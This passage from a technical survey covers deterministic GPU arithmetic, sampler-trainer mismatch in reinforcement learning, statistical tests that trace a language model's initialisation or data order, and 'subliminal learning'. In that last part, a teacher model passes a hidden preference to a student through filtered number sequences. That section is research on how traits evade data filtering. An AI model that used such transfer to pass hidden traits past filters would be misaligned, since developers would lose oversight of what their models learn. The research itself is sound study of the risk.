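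LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) compares that 61.5% with an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, another program for running language models. This figure is also extra time, averaged over six tests with slowdowns from 24.4% to 46.0%. The tests used much longer texts than Thinking Machines Lab's, so the difference between the two figures is only a rough measure of progress.

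The table gives both measures for each method.

| Stage | Method and source | What the figure covers | Extra time | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | FlashAttention-3, worst case (Qiang and colleagues) | attention gradients | 61% | 37.9% |
| Training | FlashAttention-3, typical (Achanta) | attention gradients | 24% | 19% |
| Training | FlashAttention-4, typical (Achanta) | attention gradients | 19% | 16% |
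| Training | FoldAttention (Achanta) | whole training step, 1 billion weights | within 0.5% | within 0.5% |
| Inference | Batch-invariant multiplication (Thinking Machines Lab) | matrix multiplication | 25% | about 20% |
| Inference | Batch-invariant system (Thinking Machines Lab) | whole system | 61.5% | 38% |
| Inference | Batch-invariant SGLang (LMSYS) | whole system | 34.35% | 26% |
| Inference | Same bits for any batch size or number of GPUs (Zhang and colleagues) | whole system | 22–63% | 18–39% |

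A whole training run slows down less than the attention gradient calculation does. If that calculation takes a fifth of each training step, making it 24% slower adds only about 5% to the step.

### Inference that already repeats

Batch-invariant routines are not always necessary for repeatable inference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, June 2026) found that two standard inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, usually gave bit-identical results unmodified. The GPU model, software versions, weight format, number of GPUs sharing each layer and batch size all had to stay the same. Different cards of the same GPU model gave the same results. The number of other prompts in the batch could affect a result, but their content never did.

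The exceptions were some models with weights stored as low-precision integers. Cankaya traced the variation to a routine that used atomic addition, and using a different routine eliminated it.

This agrees with Thinking Machines Lab's explanation that users of an online service see different answers because the number of other users keeps changing. An operator who records the batch size at each step can repeat the calculation later at full speed. Batch-invariant routines are slower because they give the same answer even when nobody controls or records the batch size. Cankaya says batch invariance reduces throughput by about 20%, but Thinking Machines Lab, the source of that figure, gives it only for matrix multiplication.

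Cankaya wanted to let outsiders check what an AI operator has run, for example under an international agreement. An inspector who recomputed 3,200 randomly chosen records would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who had misreported 0.1% of them. The inspector would not need the same GPUs. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that exactly reproduced the GPU results for parts of a 4-billion-weight model, including every rounding.

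These tests did not include training, where atomic addition is more common. An unmodified training program may therefore produce different bits even when the hardware, software and batches are the same.

### Why reinforcement learning needs two programs to agree

In reinforcement learning, developers usually generate text with a fast inference program, the sampler, and update the weights with a separate training program, the trainer. Both use the same weights, but their arithmetic differs, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. In a simple method, the average update is

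Σ π_sampler(a) · R(a) · ∇ ln π_trainer(a), summed over the possible answers a

where π is the probability that each program assigns to an answer and R is the answer's reward. If the two programs agree, this is the gradient of the expected reward, so small steps along it improve the model. If they disagree, it generally points in a slightly wrong direction.

Suppose there are two possible answers, both with a reward of 1. The trainer gives each a probability of 0.5, but the sampler gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Neither answer is better, so the average update should be zero. The gradient for the first answer's score is 0.5 when the sampler picks that answer and −0.5 when it picks the other. The average is therefore 0.51 · 0.5 − 0.49 · 0.5 = 0.01, which pushes the model towards the first answer. Many methods subtract the average reward first, which removes the error in this example but not in general.

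Zhang and colleagues point out that the problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, because a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different expert.

In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer. Training was stable when the two gave identical bits. Importance weighting also kept training stable, without exact agreement. It multiplies each update by π_trainer/π_sampler to correct for answers that the sampler picks too often or too rarely.

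Zhang and colleagues found that exact agreement helped in a smaller test, in which they trained a 1.7-billion-weight model on school mathematics problems. The model solved 73% of problems on the first attempt when the two programs gave identical bits, 68% with batch-invariant routines alone and 60% with ordinary routines. There is only one score per method, so differences between runs could explain part of the gap.

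Two deterministic programs can still give different results, because each can add numbers in its own fixed order. Before Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026, *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*) could write routines that matched cuBLAS bit for bit, they had to work out its order of addition, because its code is secret. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* gives public instructions for a reinforcement-learning run in which the sampler and trainer match exactly.

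LMSYS worked on the separate problem of repeating a whole reinforcement-learning run, and got identical curves from two runs of an 8-billion-weight model. This required deterministic gradients, a fixed method of combining results across GPUs and a sampler whose random choices depended only on its inputs and a seed. Both runs could then generate the same text and learn from it. LMSYS left exact agreement between the sampler and trainer for future work.

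### The same bits, the same quality or the same conclusion

People use the word "reproducible" for three different aims:

- **The same bits:** a second run produces exactly the same weights.
- **The same quality:** a second run produces a model that performs about as well.
- **The same conclusion:** new runs support the same scientific claim, such as that one training method is better than another.

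Achanta's training test shows the difference between the first two. Three FoldAttention runs of 2,000 steps ended with identical weights and a validation loss of 3.946. Runs with other attention routines reached similar quality, with losses between 3.939 and 3.951, but their results were not bit-for-bit identical.

Repeating a run exactly adds no evidence about how well a training method usually works. If the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.0082, as it did for the earlier 300-million-weight models, averaging three runs with different seeds reduces the standard error to 0.0047. Averaging three identical runs leaves it at 0.0082, because all three give the same loss. If the seed was unlucky, as in the two failed Pythia runs, every exact repeat will fail the same way, which helps a developer find the cause but does not show how often the method fails.

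Deterministic arithmetic helps researchers study the effects of chance in training. It let Kwok and colleagues trace the differences between their networks to one tiny change, and it would have ruled out hardware noise as an explanation for the high scores in Yang and Park's grid of initialisations and data orders.

### What an outsider would need

To repeat somebody else's run bit for bit, an outsider would need:

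- the exact training text, already cut into tokens, and the order in which the model read it
- the initial weights, or the program and seed that generate them
- every other seed, including any used for dropout, random rounding or sampling
- the training code and all its settings
- the exact versions of the libraries, compiler and GPU driver
- the type and number of GPUs, and how the program divided the work among them

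Yang and colleagues note that updating the GPU driver can change the results, because the driver sometimes finishes translating a program for the GPU when the program loads.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) gives a similar list and compares it with existing standards for openness. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition requires enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system, which is closer to requiring a model of the same quality than one that is identical bit for bit. The Model Openness Framework's highest class requires the raw training data, intermediate checkpoints and logs, but Hatta points out that even this does not guarantee identical weights.

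The open Pythia release was full enough for Tang and colleagues to retrain Pythia-160M with its original initial weights, data order and training program. However, they used fewer GPUs, and the new model only resembled the original. Using the original number of GPUs might not have produced an exact copy either. If the original program used atomic addition, nobody recorded the order in which the cores finished, so no later run can be sure of matching it. To be repeatable bit for bit, a training run has to use deterministic routines from the beginning.

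If they are, an outsider can check part of a run without repeating the whole run. For Pythia, repeating the 1,000 steps between two checkpoints would take about 0.7% of the computation, though the earlier checkpoint would also have to include Adam's running averages. Repeating the first step would have exposed the mislabelled weight-seed models, because the weights saved after that step did not come from the stated initialisation.

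## Testing whether two models share an initialisation

A finished model can contain evidence of its origin even when nobody kept the records needed to repeat its training run. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) designed a statistical test of whether two models began from separate initialisations. They did so because they were concerned about liability and intellectual property in models whose weights are public.

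Zhu and colleagues call two models independent if their initial weights came from separate random draws. Everything after that, including the data and their order, counts as part of the training procedure. Two models trained on the same text from different seeds are therefore independent. A model that starts from new random weights and is trained on another model's outputs is also independent of that model. A fine-tuned model is not independent of the model it came from or of other fine-tuned versions of that model.

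Comparing two models' predictions does not reliably show whether they share an initialisation. Zhu and colleagues measured how far the next-token probabilities of eight models were from those of Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion weights. The original Llama, which had its own initialisation, was closer to Llama 2 than any of the four models fine-tuned from it. The distance between two models' weights can also be misleading, because some related pairs are further apart than some unrelated ones. Interpreting that distance requires knowing how far apart the same two models would be if they were unrelated.

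### Shuffling the hidden units

Permutation symmetry gives a way to find out. A random initialisation does not distinguish unit 5 of a layer from unit 900, and neither does gradient descent. If the two units had started with each other's weights, that initialisation would have been just as likely, and training would have produced the same model with the units swapped. For a training procedure A, initial weights θ₀ and any shuffle π of the hidden units,

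π(A(θ₀)) = A(π(θ₀))

Training was therefore as likely to produce any shuffled copy of the model as the model itself. An unrelated second model is no more likely to match the real ordering than a shuffled one. In a fine-tuned copy, however, unit 5 still resembles unit 5 of the original, and shuffling the units destroys the match.

The test has five steps:

1. Choose a similarity score, such as minus the distance between the two models' weights.
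2. Calculate the score for the two real models.
3. Shuffle the first model's hidden units at random, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights together, and calculate the score again.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are T shuffled copies.
5. Calculate the p-value, which is the chance of a score ranking this high if the models are independent:

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies that score at least as high as the original) / (T + 1)

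Suppose the distance between two models is 40, and 99 shuffled copies of the first model are all at distances between 118 and 121 from the second. No copy is as close as the original, so p = 1/100. Suppose another pair is 119.6 apart, and 57 of the 99 shuffled copies are at least as close as the original. Then p = 58/100, which is unsurprising for unrelated models.

If the models are independent, the original and its 99 copies are equally likely to have the highest score, so the original comes first exactly 1% of the time. This holds for any training data and any similarity score. A badly chosen score makes the test miss related models, but does not cause more false alarms.

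The guarantee depends on two assumptions about the first model. First, reordering the units in a layer must not change how likely the starting weights are. This holds when all the weights of a layer are drawn independently from the same bell curve, but not for the fixed pattern of starting weights in *ZerO Initialization*. Second, training must treat every unit alike, as stochastic gradient descent and Adam do. A method that set each unit's learning rate by its position would violate this assumption.

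Zhu and colleagues extend their proof to cover dropout, which treats units differently but only at random. Rounding raises a similar issue, because shuffling the starting weights would change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. Training would then not end at an exact shuffled copy. But the test only requires the shuffled outcomes to be equally likely, and there is no obvious reason for rounding to favour units in particular positions.

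The proof assumes nothing about how the second model was trained, so a developer can check someone else's model without trusting its documentation, provided the two models have the same architecture. If someone has deliberately altered the weights, the developer needs a different test. Zhu and colleagues also provide one, but it does not give exact p-values.

### Matching units instead of shuffling them

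With 99 shuffles, p cannot fall below 0.01. This limit makes the test too weak for comparing many models, since 141 unrelated pairs would produce one or two results of 0.01 by chance. More shuffles would allow smaller p-values, but each shuffle means comparing billions of weights again.

Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a faster version. For one layer, it calculates the cosine similarity between the incoming weights of every unit in the first model and every unit in the second, then pairs the units one to one to maximise the total similarity. Units in related models tend to pair with the unit in the same position, such as unit 5 with unit 5, whereas the pairing is random if the models are independent.

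Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the pairing is to the original order:

r = 1 − 6·Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference between unit i's position and its partner's. Suppose units 1 to 5 pair with units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4. The squared differences add up to 2, so r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

For independent models, the correlation r varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(h − 1), where h is the number of hidden units in each MLP. In Llama 2 7B, h is 11,008, so the standard deviation is 0.0095 and a correlation of 0.1 would be more than ten standard deviations from zero. A standard formula converts r into a p-value without any shuffling.

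The model has 32 such layers, and one can shuffle the units of each separately, so the layers' p-values are independent if the models are. Fisher's method combines the p-values by adding their logarithms. If every layer had a p-value of 0.1, which is unconvincing alone, the combined p-value would be less than 2 in 100 million.

A second variant pairs units by their activity on random text instead of by their weights.

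### Results for 21 public models

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, all derived from six separately trained base models. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and all three versions of the test identified all 69. For the 141 independent pairs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

The table shows some of the comparisons with Llama 2 7B.

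| Model | Related to Llama 2? | 99 shuffles | Matched by weights | Matched by activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | no | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 1.1 | no | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Amber | no | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA | no | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama | yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma | yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
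| Orca 2 | yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

Llemma, a mathematics model, is the hardest of these cases. It was derived from Llama 2 through Code Llama, with 750 billion tokens of further training, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 was pretrained on. Even so, its hidden units stayed close enough to their original roles for the match to be unmistakable.

The test also works on models with 70 billion weights. It linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, to Llama 2 70B, again with a p-value too small for the program to store. For Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same architecture but a separate initialisation, the p-value was 0.57.

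One can also test a single weight matrix at a time. StripedHyena-Nous-7B reuses some layers of Mistral-7B. In the first block, the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁸⁹ for one attention matrix but 0.72 for one MLP matrix, so the developers probably reused only part of that block.

As a control, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the OLMo 7B architecture on the same dataset, but with separate initialisations and data orders. If similar training alone could make two models look related, the test should have wrongly flagged this pair.

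| Training tokens | 99 shuffles | Matched by weights | Matched by activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| 1 billion | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| 10 billion | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| 18 billion | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.14 |

None of the twelve p-values is below 0.05. The control is much shorter than a full pretraining run, but the mathematical guarantee holds for training of any length. Training two models on the same text does not put their hidden units in the same order, even if the models learn the same things.

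The 69 successes are limited evidence about initialisation, because each related pair shares a long pretraining run as well as its initial random weights. Most of the similarity probably comes from the shared pretraining. Zhu and colleagues did not test models that share only their initial weights, such as two Pythia-160M runs with the same start and different data orders. The test's guarantee covers only false alarms, so the test could still miss such a pair.

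### Preferences that survive training

SeedPrint looks for traces of the initialisation itself. Li and colleagues showed that an untrained transformer already favours some outputs, and that the random weights inside its blocks determine which ones. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked these preferences through training. The correlation between a model's preferences before and after training was only about 0.006, but it levelled off above the value expected by chance.

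To compare two models, SeedPrint gives both the same random inputs, which are sequences of random vectors rather than text. It averages each number in the final internal activity over all the inputs, picks out the positions with the most extreme averages in each model, and keeps those that both models have in common. For each of these positions, it calculates Kendall's tau between the two models:

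τ = share of input pairs that both models rank the same way − share that they rank in opposite ways

A τ of 0.006 means that the models agree on 50.3% of pairs and disagree on 49.7%. With 10,000 inputs, chance alone gives τ a standard deviation of about 0.0067, so a value of 0.006 at one position could easily be chance. Averaging over 50 unrelated positions would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.0009, and an average of 0.006 would then be very unlikely to arise by chance. SeedPrint compares the whole set of correlations with a set made from random numbers, and counts two models as related if p is below 0.01.

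In one step, Tong and colleagues select the positions with the lowest averages, while Li and colleagues select those with the highest. Yet both papers report identical p-values for the same comparisons, so at least one description probably does not match the program that produced those values.

The main experiments used small 12-layer LLaMA-style models, trained from four different seeds on about 10 billion tokens of web text. Some models were then trained further on children's stories or code. The table gives the range of p-values from two standard statistical tests.

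| Comparison | p-values |
|---|---|
| Two untrained models with different seeds | 0.34 to 0.68 |
| A trained model and its own untrained start | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003 |
| A trained model and the untrained start of another seed | 0.04 to 0.49 |
| A trained model and its own version after further training | below 10⁻⁶⁸ |
| A trained model and another seed's model after the same further training | 0.73 to 0.94 |

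All the trained models in the second and third rows were trained on the same text in the same order. Li and colleagues conclude that shared data do not make models from different seeds look alike. The third row is weak support for this, because one model in each pair was untrained, so the two had no training data in common. The last row is a better control, because both models were trained on the same web text, though in different orders. SeedPrint still distinguished them.

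Four older methods failed to detect that the model further trained on code was related to the original. They classify two models as related when a similarity score exceeds a cut-off, and the change in the subject of the training data lowered the score below it.

SeedPrint's false-alarm rate is less certain than the shuffle test's. SeedPrint treats positions in the same network as separate pieces of evidence, although their activity may be related, and there is no proof that unrelated models will give a result below 0.01 only 1% of the time. None of the ten comparisons between different seeds in the table gave a false alarm, but a test with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would also pass all ten about 35% of the time.

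Results from a larger benchmark of 58 public models and 696 pairs are more reassuring. Tong and colleagues found that SeedPrint scored a related pair higher than an unrelated one 99.2% of the time. Two older methods that compare weights did so 99.4% and 99.5% of the time, so SeedPrint has no clear advantage on ordinary fine-tuned models.

Li and colleagues say the method works for models with up to 7 billion weights, but at that size they tested only models fine-tuned from Llama 2. The evidence was very strong after 1.8 billion tokens of fine-tuning (p about 10⁻¹⁰⁰) but much weaker for Code Llama, which was fine-tuned on 500 billion tokens (p = 0.002). Zhu and colleagues' test gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for Code Llama, so the position of the hidden units is a far stronger sign of shared descent than these preferences.

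Nobody compared a trained 7-billion-weight model with its own random initialisation. The direct evidence that initial preferences survive training therefore comes from small models trained on 10 billion tokens, while large models now train on trillions. The unused embedding rows in Pythia-160M also keep a trace of the initialisation, but they are weak evidence about the weights that training uses.

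Differences in the ordinary text that models write seem to shrink during training. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models that differed only in initialisation or only in data order. It used classifiers to identify which model had written a text, at six checkpoints between 10 billion and 1 trillion training tokens. The models became harder to tell apart as training went on. This is compatible with SeedPrint's results, because training corrects a model's predictions on ordinary text but has little direct effect on its response to random vectors.

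### The order of the training data

The order of the training data also leaves a trace in a language model, which tends to give slightly higher probability to passages from late in training than to earlier ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares this trace to a palimpsest, a parchment on which older writing remains faintly visible under the new. A developer who knows the order can look for the pattern in somebody else's model without access to its weights.

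The developer takes a random sample of training passages and asks the suspect model for the probability of each. Some passages are easier to predict than others, so it helps to divide by the probability from a reference model known to be unrelated. The test statistic is the rank correlation between

ln(p_suspect(x) / p_reference(x))  and  the training step at which the original model read passage x

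If the developer shuffled the data before training, every order was equally likely. A model with no connection to the training run can correlate with the real order only by chance, whatever data it learned from. Comparing the real order with reshuffled orders therefore gives an exact p-value, as with the hidden units.

The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. With a million passages, chance correlations have a standard deviation of 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard deviations from zero. With 10,000 passages, it would be only one standard deviation from zero. Using a reference model reduced the number of passages needed by about a factor of ten.

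Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The three weakest Pythia results came from models with 1.4 billion weights that had become much worse at predicting the original training text, with losses of 4.5 to 5.6 instead of about 3. As a control, they compared two separately trained Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights, the first trained on the Pile and the second on its deduplicated version. The second model's data order had almost no correlation with the first model's predictions, even though the two datasets largely overlap.

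The trace can persist through much more training. An OLMo model with 7 billion weights was trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first pass through the data, and a test could still detect the order of that first pass, with p below 10⁻¹⁰. For a later version, p was below 10⁻⁴ after another 2.3 trillion tokens, though the test needed 256 million tokens of passages to detect the order.

The method also exposed a probable error in Pythia's documentation, separate from the mislabelled weight-seed models. Researchers often use pythia-2.8b-deduped to study how training progresses. It was supposed to be trained on the deduplicated Pile, but its predictions matched the order of the standard Pile, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

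Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to identify a model from its text alone, which is much harder. One method counts phrases that the text shares with each training batch. For an unchanged Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens of text and 0.025 with 1.28 million. When the model had been trained for 10,000 more steps, the median p-value was still 0.044 with 19.2 million tokens.

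The other method repeats the last part of the original training several times with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the text is more probable under the real model than under the new copies. It needs only a few hundred tokens of text. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, the median p-value was 0.0014, but the middle half of the results ranged from 0.000001 to 0.06. Only two retrained copies were available, so the results are erratic and the p-values are approximate.

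### Evidence about a model's origin

One test detects shared initial weights, and the other detects a shared data order. Zhu and colleagues would count two Pythia-160M models as related if they started from the same weights but were trained on the data in different orders, though the other test would have no shared order to detect. Tang and colleagues' wc1 model has new initial weights but the original data order. It is therefore independent of the original Pythia-160M, but its predictions should carry the same trace of that order. A match in data order is thus evidence of training on a particular sequence of data, which several models may share.

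A small p-value is strong evidence of some connection between two models, but it does not show which was derived from the other. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish a model's parent from its sibling. Telling them apart would require release dates or training records. The test also cannot detect that a developer trained a new model on another model's outputs, since Zhu and colleagues count that pair as independent.

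A connection between two models does not prove wrongdoing either, because many licences allow fine-tuning and, as Tong and colleagues point out, initialisation seeds have no clear copyright status. A search for copies in a large collection also needs to correct for the number of comparisons. At a p-value threshold of 0.01, searching 1,000 unrelated models would produce about ten false matches. The p-values from matching hidden units are so small that they would remain significant after this correction, but SeedPrint's 0.002 for Code Llama would not.

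The data-order test is the most practical of the three for models available only through an online service, because it does not need weights or internal activity. It can work even if the service returns only text, because testers can estimate the probabilities from the replies. But outsiders can check the result only if the developer discloses the order of the training data, which many developers are reluctant to do for legal or commercial reasons. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

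## Passing traits between models that do or do not share an initialisation

Zhu and colleagues' test does not detect training on another model's outputs, but such training can pass on traits that nobody can see in those outputs. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in 2025, in work that *Nature* published in 2026. At first they saw it only when both models came from the same base model, which suggested that a shared initialisation might be necessary.

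### From number sequences to a favourite animal

The basic experiment uses two copies of one model, a teacher and a student:

1. An instruction such as "You love owls" gives the teacher a preference.
2. The teacher continues thousands of short lists of random numbers.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. The student, which never receives the instruction, trains on the remaining replies.
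5. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated this with a 7-billion-weight Qwen model and a preference for cats. The original model chose cats in 3.1% of answers, and a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference chose them in 2.9%. When the teacher had the preference, the student chose cats in 91.1% of answers.

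Developers often train models on text that other models wrote. Filtering that text for unwanted content would not stop a trait from passing between models in this way.

### What the theorem proves

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem, which Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) restate in *Learning Through Noise*. It assumes that the teacher and student start with the same weights, that the teacher takes one small gradient step on some task, and that the student then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs. Under these assumptions, the student's step cannot make it worse at the teacher's task, whatever inputs are used.

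Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a short version of the argument. Let g be the gradient of the teacher's loss at the shared weights, and let the teacher's step be −εg. This step changes the outputs that the student will copy by about −εJg, where J holds the rate at which each output changes with each weight. If the student reduces the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, then

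student's step = −ηε·JᵀJg

change in the student's loss on the teacher's task ≈ g · (student's step) = −ηε·‖Jg‖² ≤ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so for small enough steps the loss cannot rise. It stays the same only if Jg is zero, which means the teacher's training did not change the outputs that the student copies. If the two models start with different weights, J differs between them, so the product is no longer a squared length and can be positive or negative.

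A tiny network shows why a shared initialisation matters. It has one trainable hidden weight w and two fixed outgoing weights, a for the task and b for an unrelated output. For an input of 1, the two outputs are a·w and b·w. All three of the teacher's weights start at 1. The teacher learns to output 2 on the task, which raises w to 2 and the unrelated output to 2. A student that starts with the same weights and copies only the unrelated output also raises w to 2, so it gets the task right without training on it. If the student's b is −1 instead, it needs w = −2 to match the teacher's unrelated output, and its task output moves from 1 to −2.

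In this theorem, "shared initialisation" means that the models have the same weights at the start of fine-tuning. For a language model, those weights are the result of a whole pretraining run. Two models that share only their random starting weights do not meet the condition, because pretraining on different data orders gives them different weights.

The theorem also leaves out much of what happens in practice. The proof directly covers only teachers that acquired their preference by fine-tuning, because an instruction changes a teacher's outputs but not its weights. Both kinds of teacher can pass on a preference. Real teachers and students also train for many steps. Zhang and Chen found in image networks that the student's accuracy first rose and then fell as the teacher moved further from the shared initialisation.

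*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reports a test of whether subliminal learning lasts beyond the first training step. A student model learned to recognise handwritten digits by copying three teacher outputs unrelated to the digits, and reached an average accuracy of 55% over 100 seeds. At each step, the researchers compared the gradient that trained the student with the gradient that would have improved its digit recognition. The cosine similarity between the two averaged only 0.0075 but was positive on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed the part of each update that helped digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing, although the student copied the teacher's outputs as well as before. They left updates that harmed digit recognition unchanged, which may account for some of the drop.

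### Learning digits from random noise

Li and colleagues used a similar image network to test whether the teacher and student need the same initialisation. The network has ten outputs for the digits and some auxiliary outputs that are not used in the teacher's training. The teacher is trained on labelled digits, and the student is trained to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs using only random noise as input.

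The student recognised 75.16% of digits with a shared initialisation and 9.52% with a different one, which is about the same as an untrained network. Transfer also disappeared when the researchers froze the hidden layer and trained only the weights of the auxiliary outputs.

The student fails when its initialisation differs from the teacher's because training never changes the weights that turn its hidden activity into digit scores. If those weights are unrelated to the teacher's, the student will give the wrong digits even if its hidden layer has learned everything the teacher's has.

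Brockers and colleagues therefore gave new random weights to one part of the student at a time. New weights for the digit outputs always reduced accuracy to chance, and new weights for the auxiliary outputs greatly weakened transfer. But transfer still occurred with new weights in both hidden layers, provided there were enough auxiliary outputs. Students with one layer more or fewer than the teacher could also learn, as could a student with a different kind of architecture. Similarly, in the tiny network, a student that starts at w = 0.5 with the right outgoing weights still ends at w = 2.

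In these networks, the student needs compatible output layers rather than an identical initialisation. Language models are harder to analyse because the same output layer scores both the numbers and the names of animals. Brockers and colleagues expect their account to extend to language models but tested only image networks.

### Varying what two language models share

Tang and colleagues separated the possible causes of trait transfer in language models by pairing teachers and students that shared some parts of their pretraining but not others. These included Pythia models that they had retrained.

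The researchers gave each teacher its preference by fine-tuning it on 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the", all completed with the same animal. Each student then trained on 10,000 of the teacher's number sequences. A matching control student trained on numbers from the teacher's base model, which had no added preference. They then measured the probability each student gave to the animal's name on 50 new prompts.

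The table shows the share of students that exceeded every control for the same pair of models, and the median gain among those students. A student's gain is its difference from its own matching control, in percentage points of probability.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia-160M, same initialisation, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
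| Pythia-160M, different initialisation, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-160M, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo-1B, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo-1B, same initialisation, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo-1B, different initialisation, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo-1B, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 |

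Suppose the controls for one pair give "dog" probabilities of 1%, 2% and 5% under three sets of training settings. A student at 6% counts as showing transfer, but one at 4% does not, even if its own control is at 1%. The test is demanding and is designed to detect transfer that appears only under some settings.

To estimate how many successes would occur by chance, Tang and colleagues repeatedly picked the controls at random from the students trained with the same settings. For Pythia-160M models that shared neither initialisation nor data order, 5,010 students exceeded every control, compared with 586 or fewer in 95% of the random reassignments. Every row of the table passed this test, so transfer does not require a shared initialisation, data order, corpus, size or architecture.

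The preference was also specific to dogs. In the two cases where transfer between different models was large enough to check, the probability of "dog" rose by 4.2 and 3.3 points, while no other animal's probability rose by more than 0.1 points.

### How far the measure can be trusted

The figures are better evidence that transfer exists than of how strong it usually is. The median gain excludes students that did not exceed the controls, which were 81% of students in the fourth row. The share of students that did exceed them depends on which training settings the researchers tried, and the threshold varies between pairs of models. The thousands of students also come from a few pretrained models. The difference between 16% and 19% is therefore weak evidence that sharing a data order makes transfer less likely.

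In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often appeared only after long training on numbers, which made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. In one test with 20 passes through the numbers, where teacher and student came from the same model, the students that acquired the preference had a loss on ordinary text about 1 to 4 higher than before. This multiplies perplexity by about 2.7 to 55, so a developer would be unlikely to use such a model.

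Damage alone does not explain the transfer, because the controls were also damaged but did not acquire the preference. Transfer was statistically detectable after much shorter training, and the OLMo students were barely damaged. But ordinary training may not produce gains of the size seen in Pythia.

### Copying probabilities instead of numbers

Tang and colleagues also used a method closer to how some developers train small models from larger ones. The student continues ordinary text, then adjusts its probabilities for every next token to match the teacher's. A filter removes any continuation that names an animal.

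With this method, students built from the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Pythia-160M passed it to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights, but acquired little of the preference from any of them.

The text never mentions bears, but the teacher's probabilities can still reveal the preference. The teacher ranked words related to bears among its ten most likely next tokens over a hundred times as often as the untuned model did. In a version that used only the teacher's top ten tokens, removing 43 spellings of animal names from the calculation almost eliminated transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. Transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply but did not vanish. Much of the transfer between different models may therefore be ordinary copying of the probabilities given to animal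 names, while transfer that does not depend on those names still works best between copies of the same model.

### What remains of the first explanation

The new results are consistent with the theorem, which gives a condition under which transfer should happen, but they contradict the further claim that transfer can happen only under that condition. In the number experiments, only the "same model" rows satisfy the condition, and they have by far the largest gains.

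In Pythia, sharing only the random starting weights raised the proportion of successful students from 19% to 47%. In OLMo, the proportion was 37% with or without shared starting weights. But the Pythia models with shared starting weights were trained on the same text in different orders, while the OLMo models were trained on different corpora. Training on different text may move two models further from their common starting point and erase the advantage.

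The theorem also does not predict how strong transfer will be. Tang and colleagues repeated the number experiment at 15 checkpoints of each of several Pythia-160M runs, with the teacher and student starting from the same checkpoint. Transfer was weak at the earlier checkpoints and rose sharply later, even though the early teachers had learned their preference almost perfectly. The abilities to pass on and to acquire a preference also developed separately. Teachers from step 85,000 had more effect on students from later checkpoints than on students from their own.

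Training settings also affect how strongly a trait passes between models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix. Each student learned from 25,800 number sequences generated by a teacher that preferred cats. The student named cats 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time with the smallest LoRA correction. Increasing the number of distinct training examples also strengthened transfer. A single failed attempt to pass a trait between two models is therefore weak evidence that it cannot pass. Feng and colleagues did find weak transfer between different base models.

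### Number frequencies

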